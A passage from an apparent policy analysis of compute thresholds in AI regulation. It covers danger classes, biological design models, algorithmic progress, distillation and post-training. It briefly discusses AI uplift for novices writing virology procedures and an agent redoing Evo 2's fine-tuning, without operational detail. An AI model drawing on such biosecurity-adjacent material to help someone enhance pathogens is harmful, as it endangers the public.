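| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High (cybersecurity) | Undisclosed | None found |

Only Claude Opus 4 has a numerical estimate. The estimate is above both 10^25 and 10^26, but Epoch AI gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may be below California's threshold of 10^26. GPT-5 is probably below that threshold, if Epoch AI is right about GPT-4.5. The other five models probably exceed 10^25, since Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10^25 even for Claude Sonnet 4, the predecessor of Sonnet 4.5.

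The European threshold would probably have covered all seven models. Nobody outside the two companies can say how many the Californian threshold would have covered. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has since stated that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

Within one generation of Anthropic's models, the model with more training compute was also in the higher danger class. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the same day but put only Opus 4 in the higher class. Epoch AI estimates that Sonnet 4 used a third as much compute as Opus 4. Four months later, Anthropic put Sonnet 4.5 in the higher class too.

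The classes are imperfect evidence of danger because developers grade their own models, and do so cautiously. Anthropic put Opus 4 in the higher class because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that a novice could use the model to cause severe biological harm.

Many other models have used as much compute without any sign of comparable danger. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP. Claude Opus 4 appears to be the only one that its developer had placed in a class like those in the table. This doesn't show that the other 32 lack dangerous abilities, because several of their developers had no such classes, and some of the models came out before anyone tested for these abilities thoroughly.

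The clearer cases include three video generators on the list, OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3, although Epoch AI infers their compute only from the quality of their output and the companies' resources. A video generator can produce deceptive footage but does not help anyone carry out a cyberattack or grow a pathogen. Another case is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta tested whether the model helped people plan chemical and biological attacks or hack computers, and found no significant improvement over using the internet alone.

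Grok-3 is the largest model on the list, but xAI released it without assigning it a danger class, so there is no grade to compare with its compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train it, about seven times as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4.5. It was the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 FLOP.

### Smaller and specialised models

Newsom first argued against SB 1047 that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents several leading developers, gives a similar warning about smaller models but does not name any such model. *Small models, big threats* (2026) gives the example of a script for telephone fraud, which a small model can write, but this is far less serious than the mass casualties that SB 1047 addressed.

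Newsom's phrase covers both small general models and specialised ones. OpenAI's o4-mini is a small general model that Epoch AI thinks probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, which would put it below even the European threshold. It was still among the agents that outperformed the median biologist in SecureBio's tests, and in three laboratory trials a robot assembled DNA from instructions o4-mini had written. This is evidence that models below the threshold can have useful laboratory skills, though not catastrophic ones, since OpenAI did not rate o4-mini High in any category.

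The specialised models of most concern are biological ones. Some, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predict the shape of a protein. Others generate new sequences, as Evo 2 does for DNA and ESM3 does for proteins. Researchers use these models to develop medicines and study disease, and the worry is that an expert could also use them to make a pathogen more harmful.

These models need far less compute because they have less to learn. DNA has four letters and proteins have 20 common building blocks, and a model of either does not have to learn grammar, history or computer programming. Good data are also scarce. In the scaling law, the term for limited data shrinks only as the training data grow, so once a developer has used all the good data, enlarging the model yields smaller and smaller improvements.

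Training AlphaFold 2 cost far less than collecting the data it learned from. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, estimate that the training cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and would cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The experimental data took decades to collect and cost about $12 billion. Three graduate students later built Boltz-1, an open-source model that matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, in only four months.

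Epoch AI looked for biological models above 10^25 FLOP and found none, so a threshold designed for language models leaves out the whole field. This is the most likely reason Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, though the order does not explain the number. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assume, 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

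The largest versions of Evo 2 and ESM3 exceed that threshold. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The usual formula gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 22 times the order's threshold but less than a quarter of the European one. By the same formula, a smaller version with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion letters, took almost exactly 10^23 FLOP. The largest ESM3 took about 10^24. AlphaFold 2 took far less than 10^23, so even the lower threshold would have missed one of the most important models in the field.

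Exceeding the threshold does not make these models dangerous. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers did not train it on the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. Other researchers partly undid this by training the model further, but Righetti and colleagues think the risk from Evo 2 is most likely low even after that training, because other public models already outperform it. They also suspect that a shortage of suitable data limits what any such model can do, though they are unsure how widely this holds across biology.

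Newsom was right that SB 1047 would have missed specialised models, because the bill had no lower threshold for biology. The evidence does not show that those models are as dangerous as the large general ones. It is also weaker than it should be, because developers rarely test for the danger. Righetti and colleagues cite a finding that developers ran biosecurity tests for fewer than 2.5 per cent of biological model releases. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3 were among the few who did.

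### Who can use the tools

Few people may have the expertise to do harm with a specialised model, even if they could do more harm with it than with a general one. Biosecurity researchers have traditionally said that specialised models "raise the ceiling", by letting experts design worse pathogens, while language models "raise the floor", by giving novices knowledge they lacked. An expert with a design tool still needs a laboratory, materials and the skill to make the design work. A general model can help millions of users with all the ordinary steps at which a beginner would fail. If the number of capable attackers matters more than the skill of the best one, a law is right to concentrate on general models.

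The best evidence for this in AISI's report comes from a comparison of two groups of non-experts who wrote laboratory procedures for a virology task. Those with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). How much this raises the probability of success depends on how many in the internet group succeeded. If one in five did, 54 per cent would have succeeded with AI. If only one in 20 did, about 20 per cent would have.

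That is a large effect on a written plan, but AISI has less evidence on whether novices can carry out such plans. It reports that novices with a language model could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no success rate for a group without AI, and the heavier users may simply have been more determined.

The division between floor and ceiling is also breaking down, because general models can now operate the specialised ones. Lukosiute, an AI engineer who co-wrote the GovAI study and has no background in biology, used Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code to repeat the further training of Evo 2 in a weekend. The original researchers had needed expertise and several weeks. The improvement on sequences that the model had not trained on was not statistically significant, and published code made the work easier,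 but the agent did most of the difficult parts. AISI reached a compatible conclusion about protein models in October 2026. It found that leaving out hazardous data works as a safeguard, but that further training may undo it.

This partly weakens the reply to Newsom, since a specialised tool no longer needs a specialist to run it. But it also strengthens the case for watching general models, because they let beginners use the tool. Righetti and colleagues want developers of these models to test whether a model can modify or build biological tools, as well as whether it can answer questions about biology. They also recommend restricting access to the most hazardous data and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Both precautions would work the same way however much compute went into a model.

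## How better algorithms weaken a fixed line

A legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP stays fixed, but developers can get more capability from that much compute every year. Researchers find better model designs, training methods and training text, which let developers reach the same performance with less compute. A model that would have needed more compute than the threshold in 2023 can be matched a few years later by one trained with less. Estimates of how long it takes for the compute needed to fall tenfold range from just over one year to nearly four.

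### Effective compute

Researchers describe these savings in terms of effective compute, the amount of compute a developer would have needed to reach a model's performance using the methods of an earlier reference year. If methods became ten times as efficient between 2023 and 2026, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP in 2023 terms, but only the 10^25 counts toward a legal threshold set in FLOP.

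The same idea, turned round, gives the compute that a fixed level of performance needs as time passes:

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h)

C0 is the compute needed at the start, t is the time since then, and h is the time it takes for the compute needed to halve. After two halving times, a quarter of C0 is enough.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate of h in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with recorded losses on standard collections of text, mainly from Wikipedia. They then fitted the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, but replaced the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D with effective numbers that grow exponentially with the model's year of publication. A later model is therefore treated in the equation as if it were larger and trained on more text than it actually was. The fitted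 growth rates are the ones that best explain why later models have lower loss than earlier ones of the same size.

Because training compute is roughly 6ND, the growth rates of effective parameters (N) and effective data (D) add up. If each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every eight months. The study's preferred version of the equation estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten versions that best predicted held-out data, the median halving time was 7.8 months, but the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months.

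The interval is wide partly because few models from before 2017 have usable data. Developers also introduced better methods and larger training runs at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The study also cannot distinguish the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. That distinction matters little to a legislature, because a developer who needs less compute can stay under the line whatever the reason.

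### What the halving time does to 10^26

Suppose 10^26 FLOP was the right line when President Biden's executive order introduced it in October 2023. After about 3.3 halving times, reaching the same performance would take only 10^25 FLOP, a tenth as much, because 2^3.3 is about ten.

| Halving time | Time for a tenfold fall | When 10^25 FLOP is enough | Equivalent of the 2023 line in December 2026 |
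|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 17 months | March 2025 | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 8 months | 27 months | January 2026 | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 14 months | 47 months | September 2027 | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer in December 2026 needs only about a seventh of the compute needed for the same performance when the order appeared. At the middle rate, the compute equivalent to the order's threshold is already below the European Union's threshold of 10^25. But after only three years, the estimates from the fastest and slowest rates differ by a factor of about thirty, so nobody should write one of these numbers into a statute as if it were a measurement.

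The calculation takes a rate averaged over a decade of data ending in 2023 and applies it to the next three years, although Ho and colleagues warn that their method cannot measure progress over short periods. It also assumes that a developer knows the best current methods, many of which are trade secrets. Its starting point is a projection, since no developer had reported a model above 10^26 FLOP by 2023. The "2023 performance" is therefore what that year's methods would have achieved at a scale nobody had tried.

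Another assumption makes the decay look slower than it is. The study measures loss after pre-training, so it leaves out later gains from reinforcement learning or from longer reasoning at the time of use. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of these gains. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with an interval of 35 to 75 per cent. A method based on loss would therefore miss about half of the progress in this group. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to closed models.

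A rough calculation from capability scores instead of loss gives a shorter halving time. According to Epoch AI, the models that advance the state of the art gain about 0.6 units a year on the scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.4 units. A year's gain is therefore equivalent to about 1.5 tenfold increases in compute, or a factor of about 32. If developers increased their compute about fourfold each year, better methods account for the remaining factor of eight, which means a halving time of about four months. The lowest and highest slopes among the Llama generations give a range of roughly two and a half to five months. Some of this progress comes from reasoning at the time of use, so the figure overstates how fast training alone has improved.

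### Gains that grow with scale

The formula also assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, and there is good evidence against that. At a halving time of eight months, a training run of 10^21 FLOP in 2034 would match the performance of one that used 10^26 FLOP in 2023. It would cost about $700 at the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024. Ho and colleagues note the same problem in their own results. Their rate implies that algorithms improved by a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, but they did not observe a gain of even 10,000 anywhere in their data. They found no compelling evidence that developers can train extremely small models to match much larger ones.

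*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two changes whose benefits increase with compute. One was the switch from an older design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), to the transformer, the design behind current language models. The other was the discovery, which Hoffmann and colleagues demonstrated with Chinchilla, that developers should train smaller models on more text. Compute budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so the measured benefit of a method that saves more compute in larger runs would rise every year even if nobody invented anything new.

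Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate how an algorithm's benefit can grow with scale. Mixture of experts, a design in which a model such as DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. A developer who already had the method would gain almost nothing from it by staying at the smaller scale, but would record a big improvement in efficiency after moving to the larger one.

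Better algorithms therefore probably weaken a fixed threshold near the frontier, but much less far below it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, the training runs are still very large, and recent methods work well at that scale. A further fall to 10^23 would put the capability within reach of university laboratories, but a halving time estimated from ever larger runs is poor evidence that such small runs can achieve it. The 2025 paper's evidence is partly extrapolated from smaller experiments, so it reduces confidence in a single halving time but doesn't provide a better estimate.

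A small-scale experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the Californian threshold, six years of better text made training 12 times as efficient, and six years of better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient overall, which means the compute needed for the same performance halved about every 13 months.

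That is near the slow end of the range from Ho and colleagues, and it is the rate for someone with little compute and only public methods. Patel and Han doubt that the split between text and recipes holds for large models. They argue that careful text selection helps small models more, because a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text. They also argue that better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models cannot measure.

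### What Anthropic disclosed

Leading companies usually keep their training compute secret, so for years outsiders could only infer that the 10^26 FLOP line was weakening. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some took considerably less, and some of the models under the line had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on them.

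This is more useful to a regulator than another estimate of h. A compute threshold is meant to catch the most capable models, but the developer of several such models has put some of them below it. Newsom predicted in the veto message that SB 1047 would miss dangerous models because they were small and specialised, whereas these are general models from one of the richest companies in the field. McCandlish also concluded that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone may miss capable models, citing an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which the threshold had left outside regulation.

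In the disclosure, McCandlish did not name the models, give a total for any of them or explain how Anthropic counts compute. The counting method could matter because using the wrong parameter count changes the compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 by a factor of 18. It is also unclear whether the totals include the compute used for any larger model whose outputs served as training data.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training. This matters because a total for pre-training alone would be a poor measure of models that go through extensive reinforcement learning afterwards. If this second-hand report is right, most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier, stayed under 10^26 FLOP even with reinforcement learning counted.

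Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training compute, guessed in reply to backslashN which models McCandlish meant. Nesov thinks Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably under California's threshold and Opus 5.0 may be too, while Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, are above it. Anthropic placed Opus 4.5 in its ASL-3 danger class because it thought the model needed stronger safeguards. If Nesov is right, California's threshold doesn't cover that model.

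Nesov's earlier estimate for the Opus 4 series was 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is at least three times too high for any model in the series that falls below the line. Such estimates are difficult partly because a chip performs more operations per second when it stores each number in eight bits instead of sixteen, so the same cluster can produce quite different totals in the same time. Most compute thresholds, including SB 1047's, don't adjust for this. An outsider who misjudges the number format can be wrong by a factor of two or more, even if they estimate the cluster's size correctly.

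The two LessWrong writers disagree about what the news means for compute-based rules in general. backslashN considers it bad news for international agreements that would monitor large clusters, because unmonitored compute may soon be enough for dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. Suppose the first version of Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient. Matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, which few organisations have. Both numbers are guesses, but the example shows why a fixed line fails only when the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls below it. No one has published how much compute any such ability needs.

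McCandlish's statement is good publicity for Anthropic because it presents the company as unusually efficient. But it also gives rivals useful information and invites closer regulation of Anthropic's own models, which makes it easier to believe than a boast. The claim may not hold for other developers. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, and less efficient developers may need more than 10^26 FLOP for similar models.

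### What OpenAI's loss record adds

OpenAI's loss figures, which Pachocki published two weeks before McCandlish's statement, seem to show efficiency improving faster than any of these halving times implies. In its main calculation, METR found that loss has fallen seven times as fast since February 2026 as before, but the factor depends on how one draws the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

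Nobody can convert this number into a rate of algorithmic progress, such as a halving time, without knowing how much compute each model took. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that, in the years before the break, OpenAI's pre-training shows little difference on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are nearly three years apart. The chart would look the same whether efficiency hardly improved or OpenAI used better methods to reach the same loss with less compute, which is how an equally capable model can fall below a compute threshold.

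One fairly ordinary explanation for the break, argued in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for about two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company applied a backlog of improvements and then used compute it had been unable to exploit before. gw presents this as the explanation that others must improve on, but does not claim that it is definitely true.

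Anthropic's loss figures fit this account reasonably well. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels are not directly comparable. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions two possible problems with the measurement. OpenAI's new way of dividing text into tokens, adopted with GPT-4o, may have distorted the results, and the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The blog's author doubts Ord's explanation, though OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

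If pre-training had become several times more productive, general ability should have accelerated as well. According to Techkoll, METR found no matching acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in an index of its own. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning, and that progress in this raised benchmark scores in the years when loss barely changed.

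The record therefore doesn't establish that h has fallen to a seventh of its old value, but it does give a reason to distrust smooth curves. If gw is right, a developer can release two years of accumulated improvements in one model, and a regulator who expected a steady halving every eight months would be far off when that model appeared.

### More models above the line

A fixed line also errs in the opposite direction. Chips get cheaper and budgets grow, so each year more developers can afford a training run that once only a leading company could. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years, the cost of 10^26 FLOP, which Heim and Koessler calculated at $70 million in 2024, falls to about $15 million by the end of 2028.

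In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed fixed compute thresholds. They estimated how much compute will be available for AI and what share will go to training, then divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. They expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (both 90 per cent intervals). In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models that were probably above 10^25.

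The forecast assumes that developers will keep dividing their compute as they did before 2023. McCandlish's disclosure gives some reason to doubt this, since at least one leading company has put less compute into individual models than outsiders expected. If others do the same and use more of their compute to run experiments or serve users, fewer models will cross either threshold. Even so, a threshold that covered a handful of models when legislators chose it will cover dozens, most of them well behind the best of their time.

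A model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2028 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2024. Whether flagging the later model is a false alarm depends on what makes a model dangerous. An ability that is dangerous in itself, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon, stays dangerous when a hundred developers have it. But if the main danger comes from abilities that no one has yet examined, the hundredth model adds little risk, because testers have already studied similar models and defenders have had time to prepare.

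Greater efficiency makes both concerns more pressing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains that it spreads existing abilities to more developers while also raising the performance of those already in the lead. If methods become ten times as efficient, a developer with 10^24 FLOP can do what used to take 10^25. A developer with 10^26 FLOP can do what would have taken 10^27, perhaps something no model has done before. The smaller developer is then closer to last year's frontier but no closer to this year's, and if savings grow with scale, it has fallen further behind.

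No single fixed compute threshold can address both new abilities and the spread of known ones for long. A legislature worried about new abilities should watch whoever has the most compute, but if it is worried about known abilities spreading, it needs a threshold that falls over time.

### Lowering, raising or tying the line

Regulators can offset the decay directly by lowering the threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, they would have to cut the threshold tenfold every 27 months to keep covering the same abilities. The first such cut would probably add little burden. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover only a little more than twice as many models in 2028 as one of 10^26. The lower threshold would also cover the European threshold's range, so developers who sell in Europe would already have to count their compute at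 that level. Anthropic has recommended this cut since June 2026.

Later cuts to the line would be more burdensome and less effective. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000, and too many developers can afford that or a little less for a regulator to supervise them closely. The decay formula is also least reliable for these developers. Lowering the line cannot keep up with spreading abilities indefinitely, but it can for a few years, which may be long enough to prepare defences.

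A regulator also has to decide how often to revise the line. With a halving time of eight months, a line that was right in January is too high by a factor of 2.8 after one year and about 23 after three. A 2.8-fold error is tolerable because developers already differ by more than that in efficiency at any one time. A 23-fold error is of the same order as the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found between efficient and inefficient models. Yearly review by an agency is therefore adequate, but waiting for a legislature to amend the statute every few years probably isn't.

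SB 1047 provided for yearly review, but its separate cost threshold of $100 million would have undone much of the benefit. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that sum bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024 and would buy nearly 7 × 10^26 by the end of 2028, ignoring the bill's adjustment for inflation. The compute needed to bring a developer under the law would therefore have risen about fivefold, while better algorithms lowered the compute needed to build a dangerous model.

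Deliberately raising the line has the same defect, though it would reasonably keep the number of covered models small, spare developers who repeat what others have already done, and let a regulator concentrate on the largest new models. Wiener made this argument for starting at 10^26 FLOP. But if an agency had raised the line 4.1-fold a year since October 2023, in step with compute budgets, it would stand at about 9 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. That is nearly 90 times the 10^26 FLOP that most of that year's Claude models did not reach, and such a line might cover no model. Because a filter's misses are worse than its false alarms, raising the line is the worst available repair unless another trigger catches the models it misses.

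Tying the line to the largest current model avoids the need to estimate h. The law would cover any model trained with at least, say, a tenth of the largest model's compute. Kumar and Manning calculated how many models such rules would cover, comparing each model with the largest at the time of its release. A line at about a third of the largest model's compute would cover roughly seven models a year, a line at a tenth 15, and a line at about 3 per cent 21 or 22. These numbers are very uncertain but stay fairly steady from year to year, so a regulator could plan its staffing around them, which it cannot do with a fixed line.

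The weakness is that one developer using far more compute than the others can raise the line for everyone. Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, would have put the highest of these three lines at about 1.5 × 10^26. That would have excluded GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, and left Claude Opus 4 on the boundary. A line at a tenth of Grok-3's compute, or 4.6 × 10^25, would have included both models. The margin therefore has to be generous, at least as large as the differences in efficiency among leading developers.

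A relative line also rises with the frontier, so it gradually stops covering models whose abilities are just as dangerous as before. It can help regulators look for new abilities, but it doesn't limit the spread of existing ones. A developer planning a training run would also need to know how much compute its largest rival had used, which companies keep secret. A regulator could collect the totals in confidence and announce the resulting line once a year, before developers begin their runs. It would first need a reporting rule with its own fixed threshold, set low enough to include efficient developers like Anthropic.

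## Distillation, further training and computation at the time of use

A compute threshold depends on a correct count of the compute behind each model, even if a regulator revises the threshold every year. A model can gain ability in three ways that its own training total doesn't fully reflect. It can learn from another model's answers (distillation), go through a later stage of training that uses little compute but is effective (post-training), or do more computation each time someone uses it (inference compute). Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union count these differently, so one law can cover a model that the others leave out.

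### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer uses a teacher, usually a strong model, to train a student, usually a smaller one that has already finished pre-training. The developer gives the teacher a large set of questions, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks, and stores its answers, often with the reasoning that led to them. Where a program can check the answers, the developer discards the wrong ones. The student then learns to predict the remaining text one token at a time. If the developer can see the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token, they can also train the student to match those, which gives the student more information per token than the text alone.

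When a student model is trained on a teacher model's answers, the student's total includes only part of the compute involved. Training on the answers takes the usual six operations per student parameter for each token. Writing them takes about two per teacher parameter for each token, because the teacher makes predictions without correcting its parameters. Training the teacher took the most compute, but that is counted in the teacher's total.

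DeepSeek published a direct test of the method in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. It used R1 to produce about 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned several smaller models on them, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. It also trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B directly by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the training makes its successful methods more likely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

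| Test | Trained directly | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled model did best on every test and came within ten points of its teacher. Distillation took little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a four-thousandth of the compute Alibaba had already used to train the same model.

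Because of that earlier training, the result is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it first appears. Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5-32B on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. Distillation let the student model skip the reinforcement learning used for R1, but the student still needed pre-training. A regulator comparing the two models' total training compute would have found nearly equal amounts.

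The comparison may also overstate the advantage of distillation. Two months later Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a model of the same size trained with more extensive reinforcement learning, and reported a score of 79.5 per cent on AIME 2024, level with R1. Direct training can evidently bring a small model to that score, though it presumably takes much more compute than a few passes through existing answers.

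### How much ability transfers

Methods of reasoning seem to transfer better than knowledge. DeepSeek's smallest student model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 per cent on AIME 2024, against 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o. But on GPQA Diamond it scored only 33.8 per cent, against GPT-4o's 49.9 per cent. A likely reason is that storing facts takes more parameters than storing a method of working through problems.

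Zhang and colleagues found that small models have improved far more in mathematics than in broad knowledge, which fits this explanation, although the finding covers all small models, not just distilled ones. If the same holds for dangerous abilities, distillation should spread skill at hacking, which resembles programming, more readily than skill at laboratory biology, which depends on a great deal of specialised knowledge. A student model with access to the web could look up some of what it lacks.

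Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that distillation and related methods can cut the compute needed for a given ability by up to about a factor of ten. In one experiment they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute. Orca, which learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. In kickstarting, a related method that researchers have tested on agents that learn by trial and error, the student may outperform its teachers. One student needed about a tenth of the steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and eventually surpassed it by 42 per cent.

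The factor of ten is a rough guide at best. Some of the examples compare the sizes of models rather than their training compute, and a student model that needs a tenth of its teacher's compute may also be less capable. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure such savings.

A developer who has to build the teacher first saves much less compute, if any. Busbridge and colleagues, mostly at Apple, found in 2025 that a developer who needs only one student and has no teacher generally does better to train the student without distillation. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or will be used to train many students. It therefore offers a way around a compute threshold mainly to companies that can use someone else's model or have already built a large one for another purpose.

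### What post-training adds

Distillation is one of many ways to improve a model after pre-training. In 2023 Tom Davidson and three co-authors surveyed others, such as giving a model tools, prompting it to reason in steps, and choosing the best of several answers. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the developer would have had to multiply the training compute to raise the benchmark score by the same amount. Most of the methods had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20.

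With a gain equivalent to five times the training compute, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP performs like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold, but its official total hardly changes. However, each gain applies to a particular benchmark. A calculator helps a model with arithmetic but not with virology, so multiplying several gains together doesn't measure general ability.

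Those estimates predate reasoning models, for which reinforcement learning made a larger difference. DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.2 per cent on AIME 2024, and R1, built on the same pre-trained model, scored 79.8 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, the score rose from 59.1 to 71.5 per cent. DeepSeek later disclosed that the additional training took about 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 per cent of the roughly 2.8 million used for V3. Some of the improvement comes from R1's longer answers, which use more compute at inference.

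Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of the total at some companies. When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, its charts showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours that year measuring what such compute buys, and found that the results follow an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cm/C)^B)

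R(C) is the share of problems the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C. R0 is the share it solved before that training, and A is the ceiling on the share for a given training recipe. Cm is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. If B were 1, a developer would need four times Cm for 80 per cent of the possible gain and nine times Cm for 90 per cent. A developer near the ceiling therefore needs a better recipe or a stronger starting model to improve much further.

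The S-shape matters to a regulator because a unit of compute can improve a model far more in one stage of training than in another. Adding the stages together makes the total more complete, but it still gives every operation the same weight. Including R1's further training would raise V3's count by only about 5 per cent, even though the score on AIME 2024 doubled.

The same problem affects a proposal from Pistillo and Villalobos to count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. They want to exclude the tens of thousands of minor modifications to open-weight models, so they looked for the smallest increase in compute that makes a detectable difference. In the data behind Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, loss varies by about 1 per cent for reasons unrelated to compute. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore required an improvement of 2 per cent, which takes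 about 14.4 per cent more training compute. But this assumes that fine-tuning improves a model no more than pre-training with the same amount of compute. R1's additional training used 5 per cent of the original compute, so it would not have counted.

### Computation at the time of use

A finished model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. A longer answer therefore costs more, and a hundred attempts cost a hundred times as much as one. OpenAI's figures for o1, from September 2024, show what the extra computation can buy on AIME 2024:

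| Attempts per problem | How o1 chose its answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The only answer | 74% |
| 64 | The most common answer | 83% |
| 1,000 | A learned scoring function | 93% |

The last step combines more attempts with a better way of choosing between them, so the curve does not isolate the effect of compute. But o1's own total training compute was the same in every row.

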